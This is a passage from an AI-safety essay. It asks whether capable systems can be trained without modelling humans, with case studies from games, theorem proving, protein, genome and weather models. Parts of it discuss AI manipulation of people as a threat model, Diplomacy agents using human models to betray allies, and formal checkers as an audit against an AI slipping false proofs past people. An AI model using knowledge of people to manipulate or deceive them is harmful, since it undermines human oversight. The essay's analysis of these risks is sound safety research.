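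Carroll and colleagues studied the problem with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it on a plate. Both benefit from every soup. The researchers collected about 16 usable recordings of pairs of people playing in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to imitate these players, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cook with the imitator. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a population of agents that learned to play with one another.

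They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had trained with the human model earned more than both of the others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage over each was statistically significant. The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for soup while its human partner was filling the bottom one. In another they usually stuck to one direction around the kitchen and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

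The advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the stubborn agents, which the simulated partner could not do. They also consider whether the human model helped by exposing the agent to more varied situations rather than by resembling a person. They think this unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents should also have provided variety but did not solve the problem. But they acknowledge that much more varied training might recover most of the lost performance.

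Later results give some support to this possibility. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people in one *Overcooked* kitchen. Only the agent trained with partners following many different conventions scored above the average for people working with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Training with varied partners can therefore substitute for some knowledge of human habits, at least in a small kitchen with an agreed goal.

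Self-play is less helpful when people want something the score does not reward. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent that had trained with a varied pool of partners met a person who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored this and added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. Its training partners had all pursued the highest score, though in different ways. The paper's remedy was to include partners with other preferences, which puts information about what people might want back into the training.

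*CooT* (2025) is a more recent attempt to have an agent learn to coordinate with a new partner during play. Developers need to supply less beforehand, but the agent learns about a particular person while working with them.

### Diplomacy with seven players

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory but can rarely advance without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. An attack often needs one player's army to support another's, and the support works only if the two orders match exactly. Players therefore depend on shared expectations, as in the choice between left and right.

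Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA from scratch on this version, where an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. A single DORA scored about 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Each agent did badly as an outsider, which suggests that the two had learned incompatible ways of playing. Two separate runs of DORA were also incompatible, with one copy from either run scoring between 3% and 8% against six from the other. Another agent, which started from networks trained on human games and kept using a human-trained network to propose moves during self-play, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

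A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built a human model into the training itself. Their agent, Diplodocus, values a strategy *π* as follows:

*u*(*π*) − *λ* D(*π* ‖ *τ*)

Here *u* is the expected score given how the others play, *τ* is a strategy that imitates human players, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *π* departs from *τ*. The number *λ* sets the penalty for departing. When *λ* is zero, only the score counts, while a very high value keeps the agent close to pure imitation. During training, the agent treats players as a mixture of types with different values of *λ*. In actual play it uses a low value for itself, so it chooses a strong response while expecting fairly human behaviour from the others.

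The researchers entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. A simpler agent, which had learned only to exploit a model that imitated people, averaged 23%. The standard errors were about four points, so the results do not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or the simpler agent, though its lead over DORA is much clearer.

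Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and they said one of its two versions was the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But Diplomacy has a single winner, and allies often turn on each other. The model of human play that helps an agent support an ally at the right moment also helps it judge when that ally will leave a border undefended. This is a small example of how close modelling is to manipulation, as Kumar and Garrabrant described.

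### Predicting human moves

Training on chess leaves out knowledge of humans only if the games were not played by humans. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) adapted AlphaZero's network to predict the moves people would play instead of the moves that would win. They trained nine versions of their model, Maia, each on 12 million online games between players of similar skill. They report that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, from random moves to superhuman strength.

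Maia predicted up to 52.9% of human moves, compared with 46.0% for the best version of Leela tested and 41.1% for Stockfish. The difference in overall accuracy is modest because Leela often chooses the same good moves as people. But each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on, whereas one version of Leela predicted about 40% of moves whether the players were weak or strong. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. Adding a search for stronger moves to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

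Later models have extracted more from game records. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, a successor to Maia. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) then beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points with a model that uses the players' clocks. Its lead grew to 4.92 points when players were almost out of time, and most of that lead disappeared when the researchers scrambled the clock data. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier systems, including some that identify players from their games and one that models an individual's choices after about 20 games.

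The moves alone from a collection of human chess games can reveal who was playing, how skilled they were and how they coped with pressure. A developer who wants to keep a system from learning to model people therefore has to check where the data came from as well as what it is about. Self-play leaves out most of this information, including the pattern of people's errors, which is more useful for manipulation than knowing which moves are good.

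### Giving odds

Even so, a self-taught system can become very good at exploiting human errors. Chess players have long evened out unequal games by having the stronger side start without a piece. A developer who wants an engine to win from such a position cannot rely on the guarantee for optimal play. If the missing rook makes the game a loss against perfect replies, every move the engine could make loses against them. Its choice of move matters only because some moves give a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong.

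Versions of Leela for chess with a material handicap now beat some of the world's best players. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* on two blitz matches, with a few minutes per player, against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Leela won 14 to 2 when it started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. In a later challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

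More time helps people considerably. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the humans had an extra rook and at least 90 minutes each, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, but against much weaker players than in its blitz games. The organisers estimate that Leela played about 600 rating points weaker at these odds than in blitz. It usually won by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooked something. In all five losses, its opponent played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

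The engine does not appear to need examples of human play to do this. Kolby Mcgowan, who has helped produce its training data, wrote in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that he generates the games with Leela's own networks, now upwards of 400,000 at a time. People still choose which network to use and tune the settings, and those choices may introduce some information about human opponents. In the Jerusalem games, Leela apparently played as if each opponent was good enough to make the match even. It often allowed weaker players an early draw, which they were happy to take, so it was not adapting to individual opponents.

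Leela beat grandmasters with a general expectation that opponents make mistakes in difficult positions, and without knowledge of human psychology. This weakens the safety case for leaving out human models, because it is the kind of reasoning about agents in general that worried Garrabrant. It does so only within a narrow setting, since Leela can use this reasoning only on a chessboard, where it cannot lie about the position and its opponent can see every piece.

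## Theorem proving: learning from axioms and generated proofs

A proof assistant can check formal proofs automatically, just as a program can apply the rules of chess or Go, so a system can practise without a person judging its work. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but in mathematics someone or something has to choose which statement to try to prove. There are infinitely many true statements, nearly all of them worthless, and centuries of mathematical writing record which ones people thought worth proving.

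Theorem-proving systems differ greatly in how much of that record they receive. A few start with only axioms, the statements a formal system accepts without proof. Others learn from machine-generated theorems, human-written problems, or human text in general.

### Inventing conjectures

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, an agent that invents its own conjectures and then tries to prove them. It receives only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. Its language model starts with random weights and would normally produce gibberish, so software limits each token to those that can still lead to a well-formed statement, though the statement may well be false. A tree search guided by the same model then looks for a proof.

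At first Minimo proved only 10–20% of its conjectures, which gave it few successful proofs to learn from. It therefore also learns from failed attempts, by relabelling them as proofs of whatever they did prove. An agent that tries to prove 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then trains as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal, and learns both how to prove such statements and which kinds of statement tend to be true. Without relabelling, the agent ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

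Minimo measures a proof's difficulty by how improbable its steps are under Minimo's own model. It labels the least probable tenth of its proofs "hard" and learns to produce more conjectures like the ones they prove. This standard doesn't depend on human opinion, yet the agent improved on theorems that people had chosen. Poesia and colleagues tested it on 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. After five rounds of 200 conjectures, it could prove that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which earlier versions of the agent could not. The proof requires induction on the right variable.

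Minimo can't build on its own results, because it starts every proof from the axioms. Its longest proofs in group theory grew only from four steps to nine. It also made its conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. The conjecture with the longest proof, which is true but of no interest to mathematicians, was that if (*g*⁻¹)² = *e*, where *e* is the identity, then *e*² = *e* · *e* · *e* · (*g*⁻¹)².

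### Building a library of lemmas

In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) describe an agent that keeps some of its theorems and uses them as lemmas, or stepping stones, in later proofs. It works in propositional logic, which deals with "if", "and", "or" and "not". The agent has three axioms, in which each letter can stand for any formula, → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

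Ax1: A → (B → A)

Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

It also has one rule of inference, modus ponens, which concludes Y from X and X → Y. The agent builds a proof on a stack of formulas. Three of its actions put an axiom on top of the stack. The fourth, MP, applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. The top one must have the form X → Y, and some substitution of formulas for letters must make the one below match X. MP then replaces both with Y.

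The statement A → A is obvious to a person but is not one of the axioms. The agent can prove it in five actions. Each axiom added to the stack uses new letters to avoid clashing with those already there.

| Action | Bottom of stack | Second formula | Third formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax1 | A → (B → A) | | |
| Ax1 | A → (B → A) | C → (D → C) | |
| Ax2 | A → (B → A) | C → (D → C) | (E → (F → G)) → ((E → F) → (E → G)) |
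| MP | A → (B → A) | (C → D) → (C → C) | |
| MP | A → A | | |

In the first MP, E → (F → G) has to match C → (D → C), so E and G become C, and F becomes D. In the second, C → D has to match A → (B → A), so C becomes A and D becomes B → A, which leaves A → A.

The agent first collects some theorems by acting at random. It then repeatedly picks a theorem from its collection as a goal and tries to reach it in at most seven actions. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, that formula is a theorem. The agent adds it to the collection and trains on the actions that led to it, whether or not it was the goal. In the example, this happens after the first action, which gives one training example, and again after the fifth, which gives five. Each training example pairs the action the agent took with the stack at that point and the theorem it eventually reached.

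After 25 rounds of 8,192 attempts, the agent chooses which theorems to keep as lemmas. It discards special cases, such as (A → B) → (A → B), which is A → A with A → B substituted for A. It scores the others by (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of times it has tried to prove the theorem and *m* is the number of times it succeeded. A theorem proved in one of eight attempts scores 0.2, and one proved in seven of eight scores 0.8. The agent keeps the theorems with the lowest scores, because a lemma is most useful when it is hard to prove again.

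Each lemma then becomes a new action. Using A → A takes one action instead of five, leaving more of the seven actions for the rest of the proof. The agent repeated this process over six generations, training a new network in each, and finished with 38 lemmas and tens of thousands of theorems.

Ota and colleagues compared these theorems with 30 problems from Kleene's textbook, none of which the agent had seen during training. The agent had proved nine of them (30%). OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved seven (about 23%) at its high effort setting. GPT-5 had a single attempt at each problem, whereas the agent had made more than a million attempts at goals of its own. Ota and colleagues use the comparison to show that the problems are hard to solve from these axioms, and do not claim that their method is generally better than large language models.

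Propositional logic is also a very small part of mathematics. A simple program can decide whether any of its formulas is a theorem by trying every combination of true and false for the variables, though this does not produce a proof from the three axioms. No program can decide whether every statement of arithmetic is a theorem. Ota and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method works in richer systems.

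GPT-5, which had learned from human text, also solved more of the problems when Ota and colleagues put the lemmas in its prompt. One problem it solved only with the lemmas was A → (¬A → B), which means that anything follows from a contradiction. The proof used a lemma that is not among the textbook problems and whose purpose is hard to see. A standard of usefulness that ignores human taste can therefore identify some results that help solve problems chosen by people, at least in elementary logic.

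### Geometry from random diagrams

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry systems apply learning from generated proofs to a larger field. They solve geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes both the original system and its successor.

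Each system combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies a fixed set of geometric rules until it can derive nothing more. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests adding something to the diagram, and the engine runs again. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, also has equal angles at B and C. Adding the midpoint of BC splits the triangle into two with matching sides, so the angles at B and C must be equal.

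The language model learns to make such suggestions from proofs that no person wrote. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine derives every fact it can. For each fact, the program works backwards to find the smallest part of the diagram needed to prove it. The model has to learn to suggest any points that appear in the proof but not in the statement of the theorem, like the midpoint in the example. The original AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million generated examples and AlphaGeometry2 on about 300 million.

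On its own, the engine in AlphaGeometry2 could solve 16 of 50 problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024. The full system solved 42, slightly more than the average gold medallist's estimated 40.9. Geometry experts and former medallists thought many of its solutions showed superhuman creativity. For one problem that had previously been solved only by heavy calculation, the system added a dozen points that most people would never think of drawing. Its reasoning may be alien in the way Garrabrant feared, but a person can follow the finished proof line by line.

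Chervonyi and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of human mathematics gave the model an advantage. They trained two models with about three billion parameters on the generated geometry data, one from scratch and the other after pretraining on public mathematical data. The pretrained model made better predictions at first, but after 200 billion tokens of training the two models' predictions were similarly good. They also performed about equally well on the olympiad problems.

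The pretrained model tended to generate slightly different points, so a search using both kinds of model could solve more problems. That benefit may come more from this variety than from human mathematics. Another model, trained from scratch on pictures of the diagrams as well as text, helped the search in the same way.

This is unusually direct evidence that a system can work without human examples, but geometry may be a special case. People wrote the engine's rules, so much of the human knowledge is in the software instead of the training data. Two of the unsolved problems require advanced techniques that the engine lacks. The engine can also start from any random diagram and produce a theorem together with its proof, while no comparable engine can start from a random point in number theory and derive a large supply of deep theorems. In geometry, the system can also measure an accurate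 diagram to see which facts appear to be true before trying to prove them.

The language model also does a fairly small part of the work. One model, working with the engine, solved 27 of the 50 problems after training on only about 200 million tokens, a thousandth of the training in the comparison. The test covered only pretraining on mathematics, so it doesn't show what a model might gain from pretraining on other subjects.

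### Problems written by people

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in Lean and covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's method of learning from its own searches. Lean checks every proof, and AlphaProof trains on those that pass. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the one geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours.

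AlphaProof generates its own proofs, but its problems come from people. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that it needs a large and varied set of statements because there is no single position from which self-play could reach all of mathematics. They turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

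This translation is called autoformalisation. It requires knowing Lean's grammar and working out what the author of a problem meant but left unsaid. For example, most people would accept that subtracting *b* from *a* and then adding *b* gives *a*. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. A translator who used natural numbers here instead of integers would make the statement false.

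DeepMind translated the problems with a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that had been trained further on problems experts had translated by hand. Its first translation was correct for 60% of 50 sampled IMO problems. It did best in algebra, at 81%, and worst in combinatorics, at 33%, probably because combinatorics problems often describe a game or procedure in everyday words. Incorrect translations did little harm during training, since AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving whatever statement it received. For the competition, experts translated the problems by hand.

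Autoformalisation has since become far more powerful. As Udinmwen reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to translate an entire proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

A developer could use this division of labour to keep knowledge of humans away from the most powerful part of a system. A general model with broad knowledge of people would translate a request into a formal statement, and a separate prover would receive only that statement. Kumar and Garrabrant expected people to do this kind of translation, but a model could do much of it without being superhuman. The prover cannot check whether the statement matches what the user wanted, so it may return a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Somebody still has to check the translation.

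AlphaProof itself separates the two parts less strictly. Its prover first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, a library of definitions and proofs that people wrote in Lean. Mathlib also supplied a tenth of its training examples during reinforcement learning. In the competition, Gemini generated hundreds of possible answers to questions such as "find all functions", and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. Gemini also generated many of the easier variations on each problem that AlphaProof trained on before solving it.

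Hubert and colleagues consider the initial pretraining essential, which seems to conflict with the geometry result. The difference probably comes from the supply of formal data. AlphaGeometry2 had hundreds of millions of generated theorems with proofs, while the steps from Mathlib came to only about 5 million tokens. Human text is a good substitute when a field has few examples of its own, and becomes less valuable as the number of examples grows.

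A system can also learn human mathematics without learning much about humans. Mathlib contains the work of many generations of mathematicians, but very little about what they wanted or how to mislead them. The choice of problems contains slightly more information about people, since it reflects what they teach and find interesting. A developer worried about manipulation could reasonably include both in training while leaving out most other human text.

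### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest mathematical results now come from systems whose developers did not try to leave knowledge of humans out of training. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude did more of the work toward the end.

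The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. They then ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Two of the checkers come with a proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks found no errors and that a rewritten version of only 76,000 lines also passed.

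This comes close to the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, even though the system being audited knows a great deal about people. Claude's knowledge of mathematicians' weaknesses would not help it get a false step past a proof checker. When a checker this reliable is available, leaving out models of humans adds little assurance that a result is correct.

The checkers establish only that the theorem is true. People who want to understand why still need an explanation, and a system with knowledge of its readers could make a poor explanation sound convincing. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

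The result counts against the competitiveness of systems without human models. Hubinger was unsure in 2020 whether progress in theorem proving would keep pace with language modelling. It has, but largely because language models learned to prove theorems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes six months of major results from general models, including 706 that OpenAI released at once. Agents that started from axioms alone have so far solved only textbook exercises, so a company that wants to lead in mathematics currently has little reason to invest in them.

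The advantage may extend to other fields. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky predicts that the same methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, general models will be especially strong in fields with a clear measure of success, where Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to do without human models. Williams is less sure that this kind of ability extends far beyond mathematics and coding.

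But these systems differ in much more than their knowledge of people. The network that Ota and colleagues trained has roughly a million weights, judging by its published dimensions. AlphaProof's has three billion, and its main phase of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 chip-days, spread over thousands of Google's specialised chips. No one appears to have given an agent that starts from axioms anything like those resources. With them, its results might improve enormously, or it might just prove a huge number of theorems that interest nobody.

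Claude's success also doesn't show that it needed everything it had learned. The proof depends on human mathematics. It builds on Mathlib and many published results, and its central argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. A system trained without that mathematics would have had to rediscover a great deal. It is much less clear that reading novels, advertisements and arguments on the internet helped, though it may have if it taught Claude to follow Alpöge's suggestions or to organise a long project.

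To find out, a developer would have to train a comparable model on mathematics, code and formal proofs, with most other writing left out, and test both models on the same problems. AlphaProof's prover is the closest existing example, but it is far smaller than the leading general models, and DeepMind trained it mainly for competition problems.

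## Proteins, genomes and weather: learning from measurements of nature

AlphaProof learned from problems that people wrote, but an AI system can also learn from measurements of nature, such as the shapes of proteins and the paths of hurricanes. Later measurements can show whether its predictions are right. People still decide what to measure and how to record it, so the data reflect some human interests, but they contain very little about human minds.

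### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2021, researchers had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the DeepMind system that made most shapes predictable by computer.

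AlphaFold receives a protein's amino acid sequence and a set of related sequences, mostly from other organisms. The related sequences contain clues about which parts of the protein touch. Suppose the 10th amino acid has a positive charge and attracts the 50th, which has a negative charge. If the 10th becomes negative in some species, the protein may hold together only if the 50th becomes positive. Two positions that keep changing together are therefore probably close in the folded protein.

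The network keeps one table for the sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain, and updates both in 48 successive blocks. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network uses two sides of each triangle of positions to correct the third. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and turns them to form a structure. The network outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is.

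The main term in AlphaFold's training loss measures how far the atoms are from where they should be:

*L* = average over *i* and *k* of min(‖*x*ᵢₖ − *y*ᵢₖ‖, *c*)

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the predicted position of atom *i* as seen from amino acid *k*, and *y*ᵢₖ is its measured position from the same viewpoint. The loss uses no human judgments of the structure. The cap *c* stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change the loss, because every position is relative to another part of the protein.

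DeepMind trained AlphaFold on measured protein structures from the public Protein Data Bank. It then had the trained network predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on those and the measured structures. In a blind test in 2020, on structures that were not yet public, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

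As with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, much of the human contribution to AlphaFold is in the software. Jumper and colleagues built knowledge of the physics, geometry and evolution of proteins into the network's design. This knowledge gives AlphaFold no information about the people who supplied it.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that DeepMind launched, reported a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. But many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict these shapes, according to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

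### Language models for DNA

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators first released in 2025, is closer to a general model of biology than AlphaFold, which does one task. Like the base models behind chatbots, it predicts the next token, but its tokens are the four letters of DNA and its text is a genome. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and a smaller one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion letters.

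Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without any examples of harmful mutations. The user compares the probability it gives to a stretch of DNA with and without the change:

Δ = log *p*(mutated) − log *p*(original)

Suppose the model gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 0.9 and the mutated letter 0.001. That position contributes log(0.001/0.9), or about −6.8. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.25, it would contribute only about −0.2. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a letter that rarely varies between species probably matters.

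Brixi and colleagues tested this on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Evo 2 was better than every other model they tried at identifying which of 3,893 mutations stop the gene from working. They then trained a small classifier on Evo 2's internal activity, using laboratory results for some of the mutations. Given one harmful and one harmless mutation from outside its training data, the classifier would rank them correctly about 95% of the time.

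Specialised systems can still do better on particular genes. *Beyond the Black Box* compares several predictors on 39 mutations in ACVRL1, a gene involved in an inherited blood vessel disorder. The smaller Evo 2 model scored 0.71 on the same kind of ranking measure, while DeepMind's AlphaMissense scored 0.94. Only 11 of the mutations were probably harmless, so the exact scores are uncertain.

Models of this kind can also design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that 16 of 285 designs could reproduce and stop the growth of their target bacteria.

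Protein language models have made similar progress. The largest version of ESM3, which learned partly by filling in hidden amino acids, has 98 billion parameters. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, reports that ESMC, a later model from the same family, trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. A companion system, ESMFold2, designed small proteins to attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of these proteins attached to their target, depending on the target. Designs based on antibodies succeeded 15% to 29% of the time.

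### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is also a rare example of a large model whose developers deliberately left a subject out of the training data. Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They planned to release the model publicly and did not want it to help anyone design a dangerous human virus.

Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly. Its probabilities also did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, although for human and bacterial proteins they were about as informative as those of leading protein models. When the researchers tried to get it to produce proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random. Bacteriophages, a related subject, remained in the training data, and Evo 2 was still useful for designing them.

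Without a second Evo 2 whose training included the missing viruses, it is hard to tell how much of this weakness came from the exclusion and how much from viruses being difficult to model. Brixi and colleagues also warn that users may be able to get around the exclusion.

The developers could leave out a whole category of sequences because genome databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. Excluding knowledge of human minds would be harder, because human text has no comparable label for sentences that reveal what people believe or want. Such sentences turn up in cookbooks and software manuals as well as in psychology textbooks.

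### Learning rules without human language

Shah doubted that a system could easily learn to reason well without human examples. One small part of reasoning is working out a rule from a few cases and applying it to a new one. Language models can do this from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Some researchers have attributed this ability to special properties of human language.

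Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether Evo 2 could also learn a rule from examples in its prompt. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, and used DNA letters to stand for the digits. If A means 0, C means 1 and the rule is to flip every digit, then AACCAAAA becomes CCAACCCC. The model was given up to 128 examples, half of all possible strings, and had to apply the rule to a string that was not among them.

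With 128 examples, both the 7-billion- and 40-billion-parameter versions of Evo 2 were right more than 40% of the time. Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with a similar amount of computing power, was right about 35% of the time when random digits stood for the 0s and 1s. Always guessing the most common answer did worse than both models and did not improve with more examples.

Breslow and colleagues do not conclude that Evo 2 is better at this than Qwen3. The format probably favoured a model trained only on long runs of a few letters. Qwen3 often failed even to copy a string unchanged, which it does easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. The experiment does show that the ability can develop without human language. But flipping digits is much simpler than choosing a good experiment, and no one has found that kind of judgement in a model trained only on DNA.

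### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather also appeals to a developer who wants to leave people out of the training data. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in *Nature*. Its forecasts for three days ahead are on average as good as earlier models' forecasts for two, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). Google DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms.

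*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives two snapshots of the world's weather, taken six hours apart. Each snapshot includes temperature, wind and humidity at points about 28 kilometres apart. The model predicts the next snapshot and the position, strength and size of any tropical storm, then repeats the process using its own predictions to forecast up to 15 days ahead. A few random numbers make each run slightly different. If 300 of 1,000 runs predict hurricane-force winds in a town, a forecaster can put the risk at about 30%.

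One of the measures that Alet and colleagues use to judge the predicted positions gives no credit for false confidence:

*S* = E‖*x* − *y*‖ − ½ E‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here *x* and *x*′ are the storm's positions in two independently chosen runs, *y* is where the storm actually went, E means the average, and a lower score is better. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass 100 kilometres east or west of a port. If every run goes straight over the port, the score is 100. If half the runs go east and half go west, the average error is still 100, but the average distance between two runs is also 100, so the score is 50. A forecast scores best by showing the real uncertainty.

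The model has also done well on new storms. In October 2026, it correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana, as Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that the model had so far predicted storms' paths that season more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

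Its data are only partly direct measurements of nature. No one measures the whole atmosphere every six hours, so most of the training data come from a reconstruction that uses a physics model to fill the gaps between observations. An AI model trained on such a reconstruction inherits its errors. *WeatherNext 3* describes a newer Google model that also learns from satellite estimates of rainfall and readings at weather stations. The storm records also contain human conventions. American agencies average wind speed over one minute and some others over ten, so the same storm can have two official strengths.

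### What the models know about people

AlphaFold and Evo 2 contain a fair amount of information about human bodies. Before AlphaFold, researchers had measured structures for only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) presents AlphaFold's predicted structures for nearly all human proteins. Evo 2's training data include just one human genome, the standard reference sequence, so it learned little about how people differ.

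Evo 2 can still reveal something about an individual if a user supplies that person's DNA. For example, Arc Institute describes a study in which Evo 2's scores for variants near the APOE gene reflected their likely contribution to Alzheimer's risk. This information is sensitive, but it doesn't show what the person believes, whom she trusts or how to deceive her. A model trained only on DNA could recognise a gene that is active in the brain without having any concept of fear. It would also have no information about banks, governments or its own developers, and the hurricane model has even less information about people.

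Human priorities affect what these models learn. Brixi and colleagues found that training on whole eukaryotic genomes gave poor results because most of that DNA does not code for proteins. They therefore used more sequences from in and around genes. Biologists have also measured the proteins that interested them or were easiest to study. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which offers more than 260 million predicted structures, has special collections for neglected tropical diseases and antibiotic resistance.

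A historian could learn something about people from these choices. A model trained on the data would have much more trouble, because the data contain the sequences people selected but not their reasons for selecting them. The remaining traces of people seem too faint to be of much use for manipulation.

### Where a general model is still needed

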